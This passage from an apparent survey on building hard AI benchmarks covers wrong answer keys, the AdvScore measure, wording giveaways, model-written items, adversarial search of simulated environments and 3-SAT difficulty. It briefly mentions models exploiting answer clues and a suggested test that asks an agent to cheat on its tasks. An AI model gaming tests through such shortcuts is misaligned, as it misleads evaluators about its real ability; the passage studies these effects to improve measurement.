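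These scores also give a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the corrected questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These estimates are closer to FutureHouse's figure than to the organisers', although FutureHouse looked at only two subjects.

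The corrections did not change the order of the six models, but they narrowed some of the gaps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Once corrected, the faulty questions were easier than the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of the corrected questions and about 24% of the unchanged ones, while GPT-5.2 solved 52% and about 40%. Selecting questions that models fail would produce this pattern, because a moderately easy question can get into a very hard test if its answer key is wrong. The revision process could also have contributed. The reviewers saw models' answers, and models proposed some of the corrections, so the new keys may agree with models more often than they should.

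Some corrections are clear. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and the answer key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Other corrections depend on how one reads the question. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. A question asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round the two models' calculations slightly differently. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who ran the models might well measure a share below 1.

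Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of confidence, because a model that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

### Whether people find the items hard too

If a correct item is hard for everyone, a model's failure on it is not evidence of a weakness specific to AI. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed AdvScore, a measure that counts an item as adversarial only if capable people are more likely to solve it than capable models.

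They fit the two-parameter version of item response theory to the answers of people and models together, which puts everyone's skill on the same scale. They then take the people with above-average skill for their group, average those skills, and do the same for the models. The margin μ_j is the chance that a person with the first average would solve item j, minus the chance that a model with the second average would. The full score is

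AdvScore_j = μ_j / (1 + δ_j) × (1 + κ_j)

The penalty δ_j is the average deviation in the most skilled people's chances of solving the item. Sung and colleagues treat this deviation as a sign of ambiguity. The bonus κ_j rewards items that separate strong from weak answerers. Its integral definition simplifies to κ_j = 1 − e^(−γ_j), where γ_j is the item's discrimination. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its items.

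The AdvQA paper compared four datasets that people had designed to be difficult for models. AdvQA, the paper's own dataset, contains trivia questions. TrickMe also contains quiz questions written against models, and FM2 contains claims to fact-check. Bamboogle has general-knowledge questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Penalty δ | Bonus κ |
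|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

FM2 and Bamboogle had been easier for models than for people since 2022. TrickMe had the highest score of the four in 2020 but declined sharply over the next four years. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the positive margins for AdvQA and TrickMe apply only to models up to that year.

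The results also depend on which people took part. For AdvQA, eight teams of three or four trivia experts played live tournaments against models, and 165 crowdworkers answered questions online. Bamboogle's human answers came only from crowdworkers. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one of them answered "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. Bamboogle's negative margin therefore means the better models beat the better crowdworkers, a much weaker result than beating trivia experts. AdvQA's lead is also partly by design, since Sung and colleagues dropped questions the experts considered ill-posed and gave prizes to the writers with the highest AdvScores.

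The penalty for ambiguity is weak. An average deviation between probabilities can't exceed 0.5, so the most disputed item loses at most a third of its score. If all the experts are equally likely to fail an ambiguous item, δ is zero and there is no penalty. The bonus is also a problem when the margin is negative, because it pushes the score further below zero, as it does for Bamboogle. The margin alone is easier to interpret.

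### Giveaways in the wording

Items can also be easier than they look. If a model writes the wrong options of a multiple-choice question and a person writes the right one, the difference in style may reveal which option is right.

In SWAG, a benchmark that Zellers and colleagues released in 2018, the task is to choose the most likely of four endings to a description of a scene. The right ending comes from a real video caption. A language model wrote the wrong ones, and a filter kept those that a group of classifiers had trouble identifying as wrong. People scored about 88%, and within months BERT scored 86%. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, without the description, and it still scored about 75%. Much of its success therefore came from clues in the endings rather than from understanding what would happen next. They built a replacement,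 also called HellaSwag, using a stronger model to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. People scored above 95% on it, and the best models of the time scored below 48%.

Tests that match images with captions had a similar problem. Typically, the model had to choose between an image's real caption and one that a program had altered, for example by swapping two words. Many of the altered captions were ungrammatical or absurd. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) found that text-only models could solve several of these tests. Its own test uses ChatGPT to write more fluent wrong captions, then removes items until plausibility and grammar no longer favour the right caption overall.

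People also leave clues to the correct answer in the test items they write. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the true answer in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's makers then released a version with two options per question. Models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests they had not relied much on the shortcut. Such clues make a high score suspect, but researchers still have to check whether models use them.

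### Models as question writers

Models now write entire test items, not just the wrong options. Bercovich finds model-written task instructions immediately recognisable. They tend to be wordy, rigidly structured and too helpful to the agent, so this trace of model authorship makes tasks easier.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to search for difficult topics instead of difficult questions. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics, such as important events in the Second World War, and writes 50 questions on each. Another model attempts the questions, and GPT-4 receives the scores before it proposes more topics. GPT-4 can use resources that the tested models don't have, such as a Wikipedia article or mathematical software, to write questions beyond its unaided ability. At the end, the system chooses the topic with the best combination of difficulty, spread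 between models' scores and novelty, meaning that it ranks models differently from existing benchmarks. GPT-4 then writes a new, larger set of questions on that topic.

The final questions are new, so no model is at a disadvantage from bad luck on them during the search. This avoids some of the regression to the mean that affects question sets built from individual failures, though luck can still influence which topic the search selects.

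The best model's error rate was 44% on AutoBencher's history questions, compared with 10% on existing ones. In economics, it was 32% compared with 6%. The model did better on AutoBencher's multilingual questions, with an error rate of 11% compared with 61% on the existing test. Paid annotators found errors in about 5% of all the AutoBencher questions they checked and 6.7% of the history questions, so wrong answer keys can explain only a small part of the 44% error rate in history.

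Some of the questions also require a model to guess which fact the answer key contains. One asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, during the Permian extinction. The expected answer is that they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". A model could reasonably answer that most of them died out, but this would not match the sentence that GPT-4 had taken from its source.

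None of AutoBencher's quality measures tests whether GPT-4's questions favour other OpenAI models. Yoa and colleagues did look for this kind of effect in ATAD, the system described earlier in which models harden and check the problems. In most of the problems, the model being tested must find the part of a text that doesn't belong. In an easy example, a sentence about photosynthesis appears among sentences about cognitive dissonance. In a harder version, the out-of-place sentence is about social conformity, which a reader could argue is relevant. The checking model is instructed to be lenient with hardened problems and accept minor imperfections.

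Four models each produced a test of 700 problems, acting as writer, checker and reference model. The table shows how these four and one smaller Llama model scored.

| Test produced by | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 71.9% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.7% | 44.3% | 47.4% | 43.6% | 28.6% |
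| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 61.9% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 51.4% | 46.7% |

Yoa and colleagues calculated a "bias index" for each test, which is the average score of models from the same family as the model that wrote it, minus the average score of all other models. They report values between −0.6 and 2.0 and conclude that there is no family bias. But applying the formula to their published scores gives different values, such as 13.9 for GPT-4o's test. This higher value isn't good evidence of favouritism either, because much of the difference comes from a few models outside the GPT family that do badly on every test.

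Comparing the four writers with each other avoids that problem. On the first three tests, they score within four points of one another, and none does noticeably better or worse on its own problems. The results on Llama's test are less even. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on it than the small Llama model, which it beat by 16 to 29 points on the other three. The small model may have benefited from the style of a related model, or GPT models may be bad at the kind of problem that Llama writes. The large Llama model itself gained no obvious advantage.

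There could also be no clear effect because two opposing effects cancelled out. Each model served as the reference model for the problems it wrote, so the familiar style may have helped it, while selecting problems it had failed may have lowered its score. The selection effect was probably weak, since GPT-4o answered 72% of its own final problems correctly. Some problems enter the test even though the reference model never failed them, because hardening stops after a fixed number of attempts.

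Yoa and colleagues also gave the roles to models from different families. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the problems, GPT-4o checked them and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the reference model. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points below its average on the four original tests and fell from first to third of the seven models tested. The other six models' scores changed by between −2.5 and +1.6 points. Yoa and colleagues see no systematic change in the ranking, and with 700 problems a loss of 4.4 points would only just exceed the margin of error. However, one would expect a loss rather than a gain from the earlier experiments with reference models.

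### Checks that find these faults

The easiest check for giveaways is an input-ablated baseline, which tests whether models still do better than guessing when part of each item is hidden. HellaSwag, SugarCrepe and *Gaming TruthfulQA* all used some form of it. A score near chance shows only that the tested models couldn't exploit any giveaways. GPT-5.6 succeeded on the legal questions filtered against Claude Haiku 4.5, so designers need to repeat the check with newer models. For agent tasks, Bercovich recommends a similar test in which the designer asks an agent to cheat and studies the attempts that succeed.

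Independent solvers working without the answer key can help find errors in it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied this idea to 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, reviewing every one that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. One key listed types of sampling in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the models couldn't see. Zhai and colleagues similarly treated consistent failure by strong models as a reason for experts to recheck a question, but did not accept agreement between models as proof that an answer was right.

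The people who wrote the questions can do some of this checking themselves. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to write out a full solution to each question, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own reasoning. Later, the questions that no model had solved went back to their contributors for another review.

However, reviewing only the failures biases the scores upwards. If a wrong answer key matches the models' mistake, they get credit for it and nobody checks the item again. To avoid this, the medical audit included questions that every model had solved, without telling the auditor which ones they were.

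Re-annotating random samples of both the easy and the hard items gives an estimated error rate for each half of a paired design. If experts recheck 100 hard items and find 13 wrong answer keys, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. With 13% wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 87%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had learned the answer key.

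## Searching simulated worlds for failures

Checking a trivia question's answer key for errors takes an expert, but in a simulator a program can score every episode and often determine whether the level had a solution. Researchers can therefore search many thousands of levels for ones an agent fails, then check that the agent could have passed them.

### Mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for success. The agents had to find a goal in a 3D maze, which they saw from a first-person view. On randomly generated mazes, they did about as well as people on average. Ruderman and colleagues then searched for maze layouts that made the agents fail.

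*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind article about this and related work, describes the search as "derivative-free". This kind of search tests the agent in a maze and uses its score to choose the next maze, without needing a formula for how the score depends on the walls.

The agents had a failure probability close to 1 on some of the mazes the search found, so bad luck can't explain those failures. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, which is why the agents could match people on average and still nearly always fail on them.

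Ruderman and colleagues describe the mazes as "surprisingly simple". Kohli and colleagues add that the failure probability stayed high even with many walls removed. Removing a wall can't block a route or make the shortest one longer, so if dead ends and detours had caused the failures, the agents should have done better with fewer walls.

The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures. Because the mazes were so simple, this suggests that the agents shared a weakness, possibly one that came from their training mazes. If the generator rarely produces a certain layout, every agent trained on its mazes will have little practice with that layout, whatever its architecture. Testing agents trained on a different set of mazes would check this explanation better than testing another architecture.

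### Estimating how often rare failures happen

The maze search shows that bad mazes exist, but not how often an agent would encounter one. Uesato and colleagues designed their guided search to estimate failure rates as well. In one of their tasks, a car drives around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a simulated human body starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls over. After training for 300,000 episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes.

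The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples for training a failure predictor, so Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in its training, when it fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting pose and the stage of training. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew a batch of random poses, ran the agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent fell.

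The same predictor can help to estimate the overall failure rate, using a method called importance sampling. The tester deliberately runs more of the risky episodes, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ_t W_t × C_t, where W_t = p(x_t) / q(x_t)

Here n is the number of episodes, and C_t is 1 if the agent failed episode t and 0 otherwise. Episode t starts from condition x_t, which has probability p(x_t) under random testing and q(x_t) under the guided test.

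Suppose 1% of a household robot's episodes involve a glass door, and the robot breaks the door in 10% of these. It breaks nothing in other episodes, so its failure rate is 0.1%. A random test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no breakages. A guided test of 1,000 episodes, half of them with a glass door, would produce about 50 breakages, each with a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. Random testing would need more than 50,000 episodes to be as precise.

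Too much oversampling can also make the estimate less precise. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when q is proportional to p times the square root of the failure probability. If one pose is 100 times as likely to cause a fall as another, the test should oversample it by a factor of ten relative to the other.

| Median or required number of episodes | Random testing | Guided testing | Saving |
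|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid: to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving: to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three. The savings are smaller for estimation than for search because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

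Guided testing also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Even after 500,000 episodes, random testing had produced no falls from 36 of them, so it couldn't be used to rank those 36. The version selected by guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

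If the guided test never samples a certain kind of episode, its estimate leaves out all failures of that kind. More likely, it samples them, but very rarely. Suppose the household robot also trips over cables, which are present in another 1% of episodes and make it fall in 10% of those, raising its true failure rate to 0.2%. The predictor has learned nothing about cables, so only one in 10,000 of the episodes the guided test samples contains a cable.

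About 99% of guided tests with 1,000 episodes would then contain no fall over a cable and give a failure rate near 0.1%, half the true figure. Most of the rest would contain one such fall. That fall would have a weight of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, which would push the estimate above 10%. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, so the method is correct on average, but a company that runs the test once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

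Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against random tests of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The results agreed closely, which suggests that their predictors had not overlooked any common kind of failure. The researchers acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of its earlier versions. For this reason, the humanoid predictor assigns higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

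Replaying old failures is less reliable. Uesato and colleagues ran each humanoid agent from the poses that had made it fall during training. For one of the five agents, this found no failures, because the agent had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

### Levels that nobody can solve

Uesato and colleagues' search could choose only starting conditions that the random test might also have produced. A search that can build its own levels can easily lower an agent's score by making the level impossible.

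In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to design mazes by placing the agent, the goal and blocks on a grid. When the network's reward was the negative of the agent's score, it tended to wall off the goal. In another experiment, a network applied forces to the joints of a hopping robot. Once the researchers lifted the limits on these forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

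Random generators produce impossible levels too. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduced AIProbe, which separates an agent's failures from the faults of its environment. AIProbe generates varied levels, and a planner searches for a solution to each one by trying sequences of actions in the simulator. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner solved the level, and to the level if the planner found no solution.

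In one test, the agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The planner found no solution for about 6,800 of the 10,000 levels, and the agent solved all of the rest, so its success rate of 32% was the best possible. When Mehta and colleagues removed the information about lava from the agent's model of the world, the agent failed about 2,100 of the solvable levels. In another task, three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. Only about 48 of the 10,000 levels were infeasible, but the agents failed just 98 of the others, so infeasible levels still accounted for about a third of the failures.

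A planner's result doesn't settle whether the agent could have completed a level. AIProbe stops searching each level after an hour and a half, and in a world with continuous movement a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists. The planner can also back up and try again after a fatal move, which the agent can't do, so a solution shows that the level can be completed, but perhaps only by an agent that already knows where the lava is.

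Impossible levels are especially common when a generator chooses the task and the level separately. For example, the task may be to fetch a key when the level is a house without one. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) addresses this by generating tasks and levels together. Its method favours solvable pairs at the edge of the agent's ability, and agents trained on these pairs consistently outperformed agents trained on random ones.

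### Regret: comparing the agent with a second one

Dennis and colleagues' own solution, PAIRED, needs no planner. It trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the level designer for the gap between their scores. This gap is an estimate of regret, which strictly means the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the score the agent actually got. Since the best achievable score is usually unknown, PAIRED substitutes the second agent's score:

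regret = second agent's score − first agent's score

If the designer walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the designer gets no reward. It does best with levels that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Agents score more for finishing quickly, so the second agent scores higher on short routes. The designer's reward is therefore highest for the easiest level that the first agent fails. As the first agent learns to solve such levels, the designer has to produce harder ones.

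Agents trained on PAIRED's levels were better at unseen mazes designed by people. In one, Labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a designer that minimised their score and 0% for agents trained on random levels. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that an agent that minimises its worst-case regret will succeed on every solvable level, provided that some agent could do so and that every success scores well above every failure. PAIRED is certain to produce such a regret-minimising agent only if training reaches an equilibrium in which the second agent and the designer are jointly doing as well as they can against the first, and in practice training may never reach one.

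PAIRED uses regret to choose training levels, but a benchmark designer could use it to choose test levels. Suppose two household robots attempt these four episodes several times each:

| Where the mug is | Tested robot | Second robot | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Up a flight of stairs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Behind a closed glass door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind a locked door without a key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

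The stairs episode has high regret, and the second robot's success proves that the task is possible, unless that robot exploited a bug in the simulator. But the glass door gets the same regret as the locked door, although a person could open it. A search for high regret would therefore miss any weakness that both robots share. The failures that Ruderman and colleagues found transferred between agents, so regret measured between two of those agents would probably have been low on the mazes their search found. A planner like AIProbe's would keep the glass-door episode and drop only the locked-door one.

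The results also depend on the choice of second robot. One that can't climb stairs would remove the stairs episode from the test, and one that recognises glass doors would add the third episode. A regret-based test therefore has two reference models instead of one. The designer selected levels where the tested robot fails and the second robot succeeds, which lowers the first score and raises the second, so the scores on these levels aren't a fair basis for ranking the two robots.

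Luck can also increase regret. To reduce noise in the designer's reward, PAIRED compares the second agent's best run on a level with the first agent's average. Suppose two identical agents each solve a level half the time. With four runs each, the second agent's best run succeeds 94% of the time, while the first agent's average is 50%, so the expected regret is 0.44. That regret correctly indicates that the level is solvable and that the first agent could do better. But it doesn't show that the second agent is more capable, which would require comparing averages over fresh runs.

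### Finding out what one agent is bad at

Recent work on language-model agents and robots tries to find out what failed levels have in common, which a list of them doesn't show. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested three models that process text and images in mazes containing switches and gates. An exact solver rated each maze's difficulty and gave partial credit for progress. The models solved only 6 of 150 episodes. The researchers traced the failures to the length of the tasks, to trouble discovering what the switches and gates did, and to a way of ending the episode that differed from model to model. The first two causes look like difficulties that the models share. With so few successes, the overall success rates are weak evidence of which model is best. A proposed next step is to describe the same mazes in words,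 since a model that solves the text version but fails the pictures has a problem with perception.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, go further and build new levels around the weaknesses of a particular agent. Their system, WEDGE, works on object finding in ProcTHOR, a simulator that generates houses:

1. The agent attempts a diagnostic set of episodes. A language model sees 15 successes and 15 failures, with measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest path, and proposes features that might explain the difference.
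2. WEDGE calculates each feature for the whole diagnostic set. It keeps a feature only if the agent's success rate differs by at least ten percentage points between the third of episodes with the lowest values and the third with the highest. A smaller gap in the same direction must also appear in episodes held back for checking.
3. It takes the feature with the largest gap and creates episodes in the range where the agent does badly, by moving the target, changing the start or generating a new house.
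4. The agent attempts each new episode five times. WEDGE keeps the episodes that it solves two or three times and uses them for further training.

Zhang and colleagues tested three agents this way. DD-PPO, trained with reinforcement learning in ProcTHOR, did worst when the target was visible from few places in its room, with a gap of 28.5 points. The other two were Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on a different set of buildings, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both did worst when they had to cover most of the route before the target came into view, with gaps of 37.3 and 37.6 points.

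The table shows success rates in ProcTHOR after one round of training on equal numbers of examples. Gemini's weights aren't public, so it received a single worked example in the prompt instead of training.

| Agent | Test episodes | Before | Random examples | Hard examples | WEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 1,550 | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Uni-NaVid | 655 | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% |
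| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 300 | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% |

For DD-PPO, the hard examples were the environments where it succeeded least often. For the other two agents, they came from episodes that the agent had failed once and solved on another attempt. WEDGE did better than hard examples for all three agents, and also for the two that Zhang and colleagues tested in HM3D, a separate collection of buildings. But if the test results are independent, only DD-PPO's three-point advantage in ProcTHOR exceeds its margin of error. That margin is about 2.6 points, compared with nearly eight for Gemini.

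WEDGE needed about half as many trial runs as an unguided search to collect the same number of hard target placements for DD-PPO. This saving is modest compared with the one Uesato and colleagues achieved, because DD-PPO fails 18% of its episodes and an unguided search therefore already finds many failures.

The fourth step excludes impossible levels without a planner or a second agent, because any episode the agent has completed must be solvable. It left only 668 of DD-PPO's 4,215 episodes, yet training on these gave a success rate of 85.4%, compared with 84.4% for the full set. If used to build a test, however, this step would also exclude any solvable episode that the agent always fails, such as Ruderman and colleagues' worst mazes.

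Zhang and colleagues call these features weaknesses of particular agents, but a long search with the target out of view is probably harder for anyone. Two of their three agents had the same main weakness, as they might if the task itself were hard. Training raised Gemini's success rate on such episodes by seven points, so at least part of the problem may have been a weakness in Gemini. To measure how much comes from the task, researchers would need to test how much people's success rates fall on the same episodes.

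A measured feature could still make a better hard test than a collection of failures. A designer could turn the feature into a sampling rule, as POPE does for absent objects, and draw random episodes in which the target stays out of sight for, say, at least 80% of the route. These episodes would represent a stated population, and none would have been chosen because an agent had failed it. The choice of feature would still reflect the agent diagnosed, and it could go out of date quickly. After one round with WEDGE, Gemini's largest weakness shifted from long blind routes to finding targets in small rooms of large houses.

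## Puzzles and worlds with a difficulty setting

A designer can also set the difficulty in the generator, before any agent has attempted an episode. This avoids artefacts that come from using a reference model, but the designer still has to show that the setting controls difficulty, and for which agents. Computer scientists have studied this question for decades using a logic puzzle called 3-SAT.

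### Random 3-SAT and its hardest region

Suppose a group is ordering dishes to share. Each person names three dishes that they like or dislike, and is satisfied if the group orders at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The task is to find an order that satisfies everyone, or to determine that there isn't one. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles like this to present 3-SAT to language models. Each dish is a variable, true if it is ordered and false if it isn't, and each person's preferences form a clause.

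To generate a random instance, a program picks three variables for each clause and flips a coin for each to decide between like and dislike. The difficulty setting is the ratio of clauses to variables, α = m/n. Each clause rules out one in eight of the possible orders, so on average

number of solutions = 2^n × (7/8)^m

With 75 variables, this average is over 20 million at a ratio of 3.5, about 11,000 at 4.26 and less than 0.05 at 5.5. The middle figure is misleading because about half the instances have no solutions, while some have a huge number. As instances get larger, the change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable becomes sharper and settles at a ratio of about 4.27.

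Search effort peaks near the same ratio. A typical solver guesses the variables one at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. When there are few clauses, it can complete almost any series of guesses, and when there are many, it quickly finds a contradiction and abandons bad guesses. Near the threshold, the solver has to explore many bad series of guesses that can continue for a long time before they fail. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that with 75 variables, the median number of guesses was highest near a ratio of 4.26.

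In 1991, Cheeseman and colleagues reported that the hard cases of several well-known problems cluster around such boundaries. In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque ran large experiments on satisfiability and showed that the random formulas others had found surprisingly easy were easy because of how they were generated. A 3-SAT instance with a ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 4.3 are both random, but only the second is likely to be hard for a solver, so readers can't judge the difficulty of random instances unless the designer names the distribution.

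The hard region also differs between generators. With two variables per clause, the threshold is at a ratio of 1, but a fast algorithm solves every instance, so a sharp threshold doesn't guarantee hard problems. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) sampled many puzzles made of ordinary sentences to find their hard region. For sentences with transitive verbs, this required a second ratio, the number of sentences per verb.

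### Language models across the ratio

Hazra and colleagues generated about 5,000 instances with up to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold but scored about 10% near it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better near the threshold than the others did in the easy regions.

These results probably have a different cause from the solver's peak, though they look similar. Ten variables allow only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly at any ratio. But guessing works much better away from the threshold, because at low ratios many combinations are solutions, and at high ratios "no solution" is nearly always correct. The four weaker models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, as expected from guessing, while R1's accuracy barely depended on the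 number. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) had already recommended instances near the threshold because superficial patterns don't reveal their answers.

Zhang and colleagues showed that guessing can badly distort a difficulty curve. They gave 12 models formulas with 75 variables at five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100% at the lowest ratio and close to zero at the highest. Accuracy fell because more of the formulas were unsatisfiable at higher ratios, but someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that formulas with more clauses were harder.

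They then built matched pairs, each consisting of a formula with no solution and a copy made solvable by a single edit, such as turning one "like" into a "dislike". A model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% but a pair score of zero, and flipping a coin gives a pair score of 25%.

With 25 variables, GPT-5 classified both formulas correctly in 79% of pairs, while models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but this figure is unreliable because it finished only about a fifth of those runs within the time limit. It still did well on 50-variable pairs with two variables per clause, so the number of variables alone doesn't explain its trouble with 3-SAT, although those formulas were also shorter.

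Zhang and colleagues argue that performance on SAT limits how well a model can do on other tasks with constraints, such as scheduling and packing. This is true of a system that translates each task into SAT and solves the result. But a model can also work on a timetable directly, and real timetables have regularities that random formulas lack. Zhang and colleagues tested their argument by rewriting the formulas as graph and packing problems, and most models gave the same verdict on the original and rewritten versions in over 80% of cases. This is limited evidence, since a model that always answers "yes" would also give matching verdicts every time.

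### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. It started a long dispute about what it means when a model's accuracy falls as puzzles get harder.

| Puzzle | Size setting | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | disks, n | 2^n − 1 moves | from 7 or 8 disks |
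| Checker Jumping: swap red and blue checkers by sliding or jumping forwards | checkers of each colour, n | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks | blocks | depends on the arrangement | about 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

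The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3. On small puzzles, the versions without extended thinking did as well or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds of model scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to think less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

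Giving the models a step-by-step algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, called the Hanoi failures embarrassing because code that solves the puzzle is freely available online.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus had largely written. The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat that holds three people for the larger puzzles, but with that boat, puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved. They had still marked models wrong for failing to solve them.

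Lawsen's second objection was about output length. At ten tokens per move, a complete solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, while the models could produce at most 64,000. An earlier version of the comment had put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected this and conceded that accuracy had collapsed well before the real limit. He then argued that models stop before reaching the limit, citing a case where a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing the moves, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

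Lawsen also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each one. The Blocks World instructions called for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding one of any length, even though the scoring program also accepted longer solutions.

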